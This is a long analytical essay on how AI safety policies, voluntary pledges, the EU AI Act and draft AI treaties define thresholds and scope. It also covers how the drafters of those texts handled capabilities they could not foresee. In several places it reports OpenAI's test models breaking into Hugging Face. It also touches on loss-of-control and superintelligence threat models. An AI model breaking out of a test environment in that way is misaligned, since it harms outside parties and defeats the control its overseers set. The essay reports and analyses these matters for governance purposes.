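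Anthropic's interpretation of its test results depended heavily on how it defined significant help. More than a dozen experts tried to use the model to plan an attack and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning the model gave specific, usable information and saved an expert meaningful time. Many people would call that significant help, but Anthropic would have treated the results as a meaningful sign that the model had reached the threshold only if at least a third of the experts had given it a 4, and none did.

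The structure of the policy supports Anthropic's reading. The policy already had a lower threshold for helping less skilled people make known weapons, and Anthropic argued that the higher threshold would be meaningless if the same abilities met both. Anthropic's standard also resembled wording in an earlier version, which referred to matching a world-class, state-backed weapons team. The lower threshold and the earlier wording both predate the test results, so Anthropic's reading was not just an excuse invented for the new model.

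Still, Anthropic was interpreting its own rule in its own favour. It said openly that it was doing so and that it would probably revise the text. Version 3.3 revised the threshold seven weeks later. Under the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model must be able to replace scarce expertise, held by perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world, whose absence currently stops a well-resourced team. This is much clearer than "significantly help", though it would have been better to revise the threshold before applying it.

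### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic did amend the text first when readers questioned its automated-research threshold. Under version 3.0, a model reached the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers noted that this was unclear, because it could mean either that AI systems would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. The second is much easier to achieve, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and new discoveries tend to become harder to make.

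In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, the company chose the first meaning and added an example:

1. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient.
2. These gains multiply, so AI development advances by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9.
3. Two normal years produce an advance of 9 × 9 = 81.
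4. The rate of progress has doubled if developers achieve the 81-fold advance in one year.

The choice affected the assessment of Mythos Preview five days later. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. If the threshold had been a doubling of researchers' productivity, the model would have crossed it. But Anthropic calculated that this fourfold gain did not double the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times larger.

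On this point, Anthropic's clarification matched the natural reading of the existing text, though the timing invites suspicion. "AI progress" is an odd way to describe how much work a researcher gets done. Version 2.2, in place nearly a year before Mythos Preview, had also defined a similar threshold by the rate of "effective scaling", which combines computing power with the efficiency of methods.

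Other parts of version 3.1 were amendments:

- **The baseline.** Anthropic had compared progress with the years 2018 to 2024. It now uses the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. If progress has sped up since 2024 because companies bought more computers, the new baseline is higher and the threshold is harder to reach.
- **Replacing staff.** The alternative test, whether models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, was new. It made the threshold easier to reach, at least in principle.
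- **The cause.** The new wording expressly separates automation from other causes of faster progress, such as more staff or computing power. Version 3.0 had only implied this by asking what "a model could" do.

The rule about causes was crucial for Mythos Preview. Anthropic combines many test results into one index of ability, and this index had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts placed the change in the trend. Anthropic concluded that human researchers had caused the acceleration. The people involved told Anthropic in interviews that the AI models available at the time had not helped much. Anthropic could not publish the details because they would reveal its research, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

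That explanation may well be correct, but the public has to take Anthropic's word for the most important fact. The company was less confident that this model was below the threshold than it had been about any earlier model.

Anthropic wrote in its public log that the update did not significantly change the policy's substance. The changelog inside the policy is more accurate, since it mentions "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. But Anthropic dated the new text, put it into effect and published a marked-up comparison with the old one before announcing how it had classified the model. OpenAI, by contrast, released GPT-5.3-Codex without first fixing the wording it called ambiguous.

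Version 3.4, in July, raised the baseline again. Progress must now be double both the expected rate and the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. This could prevent false alarms from a short burst of progress. But outsiders have reason to be wary when a company repeatedly makes a threshold harder to reach as its models approach it.

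### Persuasion and the design of lists

Developers can also change which capabilities are on their lists. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic had mentioned persuasive models in a footnote to version 2.2, but said it did not yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it.

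OpenAI's decision fits its criteria for tracking a capability, because manipulation of public opinion may be gradual and hard to test for. But rules about use mostly take effect once people have access to a model, while a threshold can require safeguards before release. The danger also remained relevant, since OpenAI's later framework for regulators covers it.

The effect of leaving a capability out depends on the kind of list. A closed list, such as Anthropic's four thresholds or OpenAI's Tracked Categories, covers only the capabilities named in it, so a new capability creates no duty until the developer amends the list. With a closed list, everyone knows in advance what the developer must do, which suits thresholds that require expensive safeguards. But the developer may be slow to add a danger when doing so would delay its own product.

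The policy's list of dangers is open-ended. Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover those dangers "at a minimum", so Anthropic may add hacking without changing the text, but it is not required to. The old entry on Cyber Operations was more useful because it required Anthropic to test for a named capability and record any notable results, even though Anthropic had not settled on a threshold.

A catch-all describes a harm and covers anything that could cause it. According to the system card, Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which it wrote for regulators, applies to "foreseeable and material risks of large-scale harm" and gives much the same figures for deaths and damage as SB 53. A cyberattack could easily reach those figures, so this definition covers hacking without naming it. The word "foreseeable" might exclude a danger that nobody could have expected. A catch-all also cannot specify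 the right safeguards in advance, because its drafters do not know what the danger will be.

A developer can use both a catch-all to decide which dangers it must assess and a closed list for dangers it already knows how to guard against. It could also set a deadline for publishing the assessment and deciding whether to add a threshold. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to publish a rating of the risk that people would use Mythos Preview to hack, but it could still have chosen the same restrictions.

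## Pledges to governments and the EU AI Act: which future models they include

A document's list of dangers matters only for the models the document covers. A company's safety framework usually applies to whatever that company builds. Statutes and pledges to governments cover many developers, and their drafters did not want to burden the makers of every small model, so they wrote scope clauses that select the most powerful models. The White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU AI Act each use a different test, and a new model can meet one and fail another.

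### The White House commitments and the word "current"

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased weights, marking AI-generated audio and images, and reporting publicly on what their models could do. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promises that mention particular models apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The document's examples of that frontier are GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2.

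The word "current" is ambiguous here, and "currently" caused similar trouble in the ABM Treaty. If it means the frontier of July 2023, the promises cover nearly every leading model of 2026 and many cheap ones, which are all stronger than GPT-4 was. If it means the frontier on the day a company releases a model, the promises don't cover a model that is slightly weaker than a rival's best at release.

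The fixed date is the better reading because the drafters named particular systems, which would be an odd way to describe a frontier they expected to move within months. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, read the clause this way within days, taking it to exclude any model no more capable than GPT-4. The companies could object that they never agreed to bring in outside experts for every inexpensive model that eventually beats GPT-4. That is a fair reason to revise the clause, but they have known since 2023 that their models would improve.

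When eight more companies joined in September 2023, the administration changed the clause. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* covers models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. This made sense for firms such as Adobe and Salesforce, which might never have built a rival to GPT-4 and would otherwise have promised very little. But it lets a developer leave out a cheaper model that is slightly less powerful than its flagship, however much damage that model could do.

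The commitments cover new capabilities better than new kinds of release. The companies agreed to test in areas "including" misuse and national security, and to pay special attention to finding software flaws, controlling physical systems and self-replication. The list therefore covered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability almost three years before Anthropic announced the model. But the detailed testing regime is for "major public releases", so it does not clearly apply to a restricted release like Mythos Preview's, or to a model that does harm during a test, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face.

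Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies also did not explain how test results would affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore find something alarming, release the model anyway and still keep its promise to test.

### Whether the companies still keep these promises

The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. California's SB 53 covers safety frameworks and incident reports but not, for instance, the marking of AI-generated images. The EU AI Act covers most of the eight subjects, but this gives a company only a weak argument that its commitments have expired, because the companies made the commitments to the American government, which presented them as a first step towards binding rules of its own. European law also does not apply to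 a model that a company offers only to Americans.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in 2025, but this did not undo the pledges, as Wang, Huang and colleagues noted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). All seven original companies had affirmed the same eight practices at Seoul in May 2024, and Apple signed the White House commitments that July. There is less evidence about what the companies have thought of the pledges since. Nobody set up a system to monitor the pledges, so a company could drop one without having to tell anyone.

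Wang and colleagues assessed how well the companies had complied. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 decisions, relying only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed about 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording, which suggests that the wording is unclear even to readers with no commercial interest in how it is interpreted.

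The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, Anthropic second with 80 and Apple last with 13. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of testing for every kind of risk on the list. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 in another. The lower figure must be right, because no company earned more than two of the three available points, and even if the other five had all earned two, the average would be only 21 per cent.

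A low score does not prove that a company broke its word, because the companies had not agreed to publish any evidence beyond the promised public reports, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Some high scores also mean little. The average for marking AI-generated media was 92 per cent, but half the companies made no audio or image models and got those points automatically. The researchers scored only each company's flagship model, so the results leave out the smaller models that the July 2023 wording may also cover.

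### Seoul's moving frontier

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 all apply only to frontier AI, and they do not name any models. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

A definition like this never needs updating, because the commitments still apply if the best models acquire an ability nobody imagined in 2024 or developers build them by a different method. Small developers also know they can ignore the commitments until they catch up with the leaders.

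The disadvantage of a moving definition is that dangerous models can drop out of scope. Suppose the best models score 100 on some measure of ability this year and 150 next year. A model released next year with a score of 120 would be more capable than anything available today, but it would not be at the frontier. If this year's best models can help someone make a biological weapon, that model probably can too. The best defence of the moving definition is that society adapts, for example when programmers use newer models to repair the flaws that older ones can find. That is plausible for hacking, but less so for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take much longer to produce than software repairs.

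A model that was at the frontier when its developer built it should remain covered, because the companies promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle". The pledges do not cover models that arrive late and never reach the frontier.

It is also unclear whether "the most advanced models" include those that the public cannot use. If they do, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back, could have put competitors' best models outside the definition, since none of them might have matched it. The competitors' promises would then not have applied to those models. It makes more sense to read the phrase as referring to a group of leading models, even if the best is somewhat ahead of the others.

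The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set. Anthropic signed this, but in February 2026 it limited its duty to delay development to two situations. That change may still comply with the Seoul text, whose opening paragraph allows companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to evolve if they publish the changes and their reasons. The promise not to develop is in paragraph IV, so the express reference to all eight paragraphs favours Anthropic, although a promise not to do something is not naturally called an "approach". If the promise does count as an approach, each signatory can amend even the firmest promise in the document by itself.

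### How general-purpose models got into the EU AI Act

The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU laws, published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The draft was based on the idea that the risk of an AI system depends on how people use it. A system for sorting job applications would face strict rules, while a spam filter would not. A general-purpose model has no single use, so the strict rules would not apply to it until somebody built a particular product with it.

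Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group where Uuk works, warned of this gap in August 2021. That November the Slovenian government, then chairing the member states' negotiations, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own rules. France developed the idea in 2022, and by the end of that year the member states had agreed on some duties for developers. ChatGPT came out around then and made the matter urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed graded rules for the models themselves, and the negotiators settled the final version in December.

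Uuk's employer has an interest in showing that its warning was right, but the dates support the claim that the gap was known before ChatGPT. The drafters were lucky that ChatGPT appeared while they could still change the text. If the Act had already been law, a court might have had to decide what use a chatbot's maker "intended", much as English judges had to decide whether a cloned embryo legally counted as an embryo.

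Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must respect copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

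The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model.

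Like the Seoul definition, this one shifts as the most advanced models improve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that it does not refer to a fixed level of capability. But the Act adds a fixed number that is easier to check. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers).

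The developer of such a model must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but must supply the evidence and cannot avoid the classification by pointing to good safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

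The Commission may change the threshold itself, without waiting for a new Act, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as something it must do when necessary. For many large language models, it gives a simple approximation:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A company can use the formula to see how close it is to the threshold:

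1. A model has 100 billion parameters, or 10^11, and trains on 15 trillion tokens, or 1.5 × 10^13.
2. Its training takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, which is 10 per cent below the threshold.
3. The developer later trains it on another 2 trillion tokens. This adds 1.2 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

The guidelines accept estimates within 30 per cent of the true figure, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 in good faith may already have passed 10^25.

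### Later training, copied abilities and longer reasoning

The extra training in the example counts because the Commission treats everything a developer does after the main training run starts as work on the same model, even after release. Developers must generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples, keeps them private, and trains on only the best ten, it must count the computation used to write all 100.

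Some computation does not count toward the threshold, however. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, the guidelines let it leave out the computation used to train the larger model. The small model can therefore gain abilities that took a lot of computation to develop and still stay below the threshold. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original amount of computation, which in the example would be 3 × 10^24 operations. It could make the model much more capable with less than that.

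Many recent models also do better if they spend longer reasoning before they answer. The Act counts computation used for training, which does not include this reasoning, although the guidelines do not list it among their exclusions and someone could argue that it "contributed" to the model's capabilities.

The Act's recitals support this narrower view. Recitals are numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give the legislators' reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that they do not bind anyone by themselves, but courts read the articles in light of them. Recital 111 of the AI Act says that the total includes methods meant to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as fine-tuning, whereas reasoning for a user happens after deployment. The same phrase also seems to conflict with the Commission's view that training after release counts, though the Commission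 could answer that each improved version is a new deployment.

Recitals are good evidence of purpose because the legislators adopt them together with the rules, but a court cannot use one to contradict an article.

The Act covers a small model that reaches frontier capabilities through reasoning, because the definition of high-impact capabilities does not depend on how a model got them. But the developer's automatic duty to notify depends on the amount of training, so the Commission would have to notice such a model and designate it.

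The three tests can give quite different answers about hypothetical models that companies might release in December 2026:

| Model | White House, July 2023 (fixed frontier) | Seoul | EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most capable general-purpose model yet | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Stronger than GPT-4 but well behind the best of 2026; trained with 2 × 10^25 operations | Covered | Probably not | Presumed covered, but the developer can argue that it is no longer among the most advanced |
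| The same ability, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations | Covered | Probably not | Only if the Commission designates it, for example because of its impact |
| Excellent at hacking, poor at everything else | Probably not | Not covered | Not covered |

### Dangers the Code of Practice does not name

The Act leaves detailed safety measures for these models to a Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code to show how they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

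Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four named ones. They list the risks their model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, using what is known about similar models and past incidents. They then decide which of these are systemic and analyse them in the same way as the four named risks. For example, a signatory would have to consider whether its model could crash financial markets.

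The signatory makes the initial judgement, so it could overlook a risk or dismiss it too easily. It might also argue that a harm was not "foreseeable", a word used in the Act's definition. But the definition also covers "actual" harm, so that argument would fail once the harm had occurred.

Anthropic had left hacking out of its own policy's thresholds, but it signed the Code, which names cyberattacks, so it had to include hacking when assessing a model on the EU market. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that limiting Mythos Preview to vetted partners is the kind of measure the EU guidance suggests. EU law may have given Anthropic another reason for caution, though in April 2026 the Commission could not yet fine anyone.

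More than twenty companies have signed the Code, according to Uuk. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that does not sign must still follow the Act and show by other means that it does. Signing does not guarantee that a company complies. A recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect".

The Act is weaker on models that a company keeps to itself. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they reach the market, although the European Commission says that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. These positions are consistent if the rules cover a model's development once the company releases it in the EU or prepares to. The Act probably does not cover a model that never reaches the EU market, even if it attacks another company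 during a test, as OpenAI's unreleased model did in July 2026. However, the Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally in a process essential to a product or service that the company provides to others.

### Whether the Act covers AI agents

An AI agent uses a model to carry out tasks, often with tools such as a web browser and with little supervision. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within AI Act* concludes that the existing definitions are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and adding an interface also makes it an AI system.

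Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the AI Act's definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*). The Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", and does not mention actions.

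The Commission has the better argument. The words "such as" leave the list open, and the same definition refers to "varying levels of autonomy", so the drafters were not thinking only of passive programs. An agent that books a flight also makes a decision and generates content, in the ordinary sense of those words, because it chooses the flight and writes the commands that book it.

The Act's requirements for agents are less clear. Staes-Polet, in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act sets duties for both the model and the system built around it. Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* argues that the duties for the most powerful models are still vague and calls for technical standards that explicitly cover agents, including how people should oversee them.

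The Act's rules for high-risk systems are a particular problem because they still depend largely on intended use. Suppose a company sells an agent for general office work and a customer uses it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is a high-risk use, but the company may say it never intended the agent for that. The Act solved this problem for models by regulating them directly, but the problem returns when a single agent can do almost any job.

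### What the EU changed in 2026

In July 2026, almost two years after the Act came into force, the EU amended it to address, among other things, "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic naked images. The Act already banned eight practices, and legislators added a ninth that covers child sexual abuse material and realistic naked images made without the person's consent. They explained in the amending regulation that systems producing such material had become widespread since they adopted the original Act.

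The new ban applies to systems that developers design for this purpose. It also applies to general image generators if such results are foreseeable and repeatable and the developer has not taken reasonable precautions. A developer therefore cannot avoid the ban just by advertising a different use. As with the tax order on digital newspapers, amendment allowed a more detailed rule than judges could have supplied. But it also caused delay, and the ban took effect only on 2 December 2026.

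The amendments also postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses, because the technical standards were not ready. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), some now start in December 2027 and others in August 2028. Another change put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one regulator can examine both an agent and the model inside it. None of the amending regulation's 47 recitals mentions changing the compute threshold.

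The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Late that month the Commission asked more than 30 companies for information about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing their answers in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), and the requests did not mean that any company had broken the law. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, noted criticism that enforcement was slow and under-resourced. The Commission's guidelines show how it will interpret the Act when enforcing it, but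 they do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

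## Where agreements about AI depart from treaties between states

People who propose international rules for AI often take arms control as their model. The usual methods for reading arms control treaties work best when six things are true:

1. The parties control the conduct that the treaty regulates.
2. No party can change the text alone.
3. The parties' later practice settles what doubtful words mean.
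4. Each party can see whether the others comply.
5. The parties can amend the treaty faster than its subject changes.
6. The thing they regulate cannot act for itself or read the treaty.

All six were roughly true of the ABM Treaty. The American and Soviet governments owned every interceptor missile, could amend the treaty only with each other's consent, and could photograph each other's radars from space. Officials had thirteen years to build up a practice of applying the treaty before the argument about lasers began, and the missiles could not violate it on their own.

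Two texts show how much of this carries over to AI. The first is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The second, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is an unsigned draft of fifteen articles for a halt led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects human extinction if developers use present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental tasks. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they call many of its numbers guesses.

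The Council of Europe's AI convention is not yet in force. Albania became its 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU had ratified it a month earlier, according to another Council of Europe notice (2026). In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database still listed no other ratification on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four more governments ratified in December 2026, the convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

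### Broad definitions and private companies

The convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says the drafters knew AI would bring challenges "not yet foreseeable at the time of drafting". They therefore covered everything from a system's design to its retirement, and borrowed a definition of AI that they thought flexible enough to outlast changes in technology. The definition closely resembles the EU's and covers agents for the same reasons. The explanatory report is good evidence of what the drafters wanted, though it is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

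A new capability will therefore seldom fall outside the convention. Suppose a model learned to infer people's political views from the way they walk. The convention would cover this even if the negotiators never imagined it, because it plainly threatens privacy. The convention is less clear about what a government would have to do. Each party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, and the explanatory report allows a government to rely on laws it already has. Negotiators can agree to a wide scope more easily when the duties are this general.

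The convention is much narrower about who must comply. Governments must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other private activity, they must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. Each government declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway chose the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU said it would apply the principles through its AI Act. The same company could face different duties in Norway and Ukraine under one treaty.

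Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises this lack of clarity because private companies do so much of AI development. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces the treatment of public and private actors to the context in which states negotiated the treaty.

The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. Opinio Juris calls the security exemption a blanket one, which is fair as far as the convention's own duties go, but the convention also includes an understanding that such activities will respect human rights law. A government could still use a new surveillance model for national security without reporting on it to the other parties.

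The convention also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exception might cover an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, because a break-in can expose private data. The exception depends on what the test had the "potential" to do, and a test of hacking ability with a weak barrier around it has that potential, even if OpenAI meant to isolate it. The United States has not ratified the convention, so the argument is hypothetical for OpenAI.

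A stronger treaty is possible despite private ownership. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a government answers to other states for what its companies do in space, and it must authorise and continually supervise them. Other treaties have covered companies too. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and changed its Clean Air Act to carry out an agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Council of Europe's negotiators could have written a similar duty for AI companies, but they let each state choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to those companies or take other measures.

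The MIRI draft would let governments control AI companies by controlling their computer chips. Within 120 days, each government would have to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a monitored facility. Companies could keep their chips and run existing models on them. The plan depends on the chip industry being unusually concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. This concentration would give governments a starting point for controlling AI companies, though China is building its own supply chain.

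### Who can change the text

Amending the Council of Europe's convention is slow because the organisation's Committee of Ministers must approve the change, every party must accept it, and another thirty days must pass. But a government may at any time amend its declaration about private companies, which is the part of the treaty that matters most to AI developers. Norway could switch to "other appropriate measures" next year without anyone else's consent, provided that the measures still fit the convention's purpose.

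Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would make amendments by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. An amendment would bind every other country as soon as those two agreed on it. France or India could recommend a change but could not block one. A country that objected could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was pursuing superintelligence.

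Other countries might reasonably refuse to sign on those terms. In international law, states are the "masters" of their treaties, as Binder puts it in *Change and the Law of Treaties*, and normally decide for themselves whether to accept new obligations. The best reply is that they would have consented to the procedure in advance. Members of the United Nations did something similar, because an amendment to the UN Charter binds all of them once two thirds, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. But that requires far more than two countries. Scher and colleagues chose a small council because it can act quickly, and they expect other powerful states to bargain for seats.

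A company is in an easier position than any of these governments because it can usually rewrite its safety policy without anyone else's agreement. This raises the question of whether a promise can bind the company that made it when no one else is a party to it.

### When a public promise binds

The International Court of Justice considered that question in the *Nuclear Tests* cases. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but in 1974 the French president and his ministers said publicly that the atmospheric tests planned for that summer would be the last.

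In December 1974 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements had bound France. No other country had to accept the promise or give anything in return. The judges found the promise binding because France had made it publicly and, in their view, had intended to be bound by it. Other governments were entitled to rely on France's good faith, so France could not change its mind arbitrarily. The Court then dismissed the cases because there was nothing left to decide. Critics have objected that France may never have intended to be bound.

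A promise of this kind still covers only what its author said. In 1995 France announced that it would resume underground testing, and New Zealand asked the Court to reopen its case. New Zealand had sued because it feared radioactive contamination, which underground tests might also cause. The Court refused, by twelve votes to three, because its earlier judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

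A company's safety pledge looks similar, since the company also speaks publicly, about its own future conduct, to people who may rely on what it says. But the pledge differs from France's in several ways:

- **Legal status.** The Court's rule is about states. A company cannot appear before the Court, and no government could sue it there.
- **Intention.** France attached no condition to its promise. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", which is strong evidence that it did not intend to give up the power to revise.
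- **Domestic law.** Courts usually enforce a promise only if it is part of a bargain, or if a particular person reasonably relied on it and suffered as a result. The general public will often fail both tests.

Statutes such as California's SB 53 can fill some of this gap.

The judges in *Nuclear Tests* also said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted narrowly. That rule protects a government from losing sovereign powers through a careless remark. A company has no sovereignty to protect, so it has little claim to the same benefit. OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing resembles France's promise more than most pledges do, because OpenAI worded it firmly and addressed it to everyone.

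### Practice and inspection

Later practice did much to settle the meaning of the ABM Treaty. It can do less to clarify agreements about AI, because a generation of models may last only a few months and a question may disappear before governments agree on an answer. Binder also notes that later practice counts under the Vienna Convention's rules only if it involves all the parties. The different declarations on private companies make a common practice under the Council of Europe's convention less likely. A developer's repeated reading of its own policy shows only how that developer understands it.

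The convention's main substitute is a Conference of the Parties, where governments can recommend interpretations, discuss amendments and help settle disputes. No court has jurisdiction over disputes between them. The text is also a framework convention. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes this kind of treaty as the start of a two-step process, in which states agree on general terms and add detailed rules later. Climate treaties work this way, with annual conferences that keep the subject in front of governments. Binder notes a drawback, that ministers and diplomats make important decisions that parliaments would otherwise have made.

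Governments that cannot agree on how to update a treaty may be tempted to change it on their own. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams together on the Danube, and Hungary later abandoned the work. Slovakia told the International Court of Justice that damming the river on its own territory was an "approximate application" of the treaty. The Court rejected this argument in 1997 and told the two countries to negotiate, but they had still not reached a settlement more than 25 years later. A government that thought an AI treaty's computing limit was out of date could not enforce a lower one against its neighbours on its own authority.

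The two AI texts differ most on inspection. Parties to the Council of Europe's convention must report on what they have done within two years and appoint national bodies to check compliance, but no foreign inspector may visit a data centre. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would work inside data centres continuously, and governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a secret site with 10,000 H100s, but that one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult to find.

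A serious weakness of the draft is that the Executive Council would have to approve each surprise inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The draft does let both governments run their own intelligence operations, and each would presumably treat a veto as a warning, but a veto would be poor evidence of what is in the building.

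Research is harder to monitor than chips. The paper estimates that about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies, and it proposes interviews, whistleblower protection and auditors placed in high-risk organisations. It acknowledges that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

### Limits that have to move

The MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This definition fits the purpose, but nobody could safely test whether an AI meets it. The draft therefore treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

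| Training computation | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and the developer may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, unless officials grant an exemption |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model from before the agreement | Prohibited |

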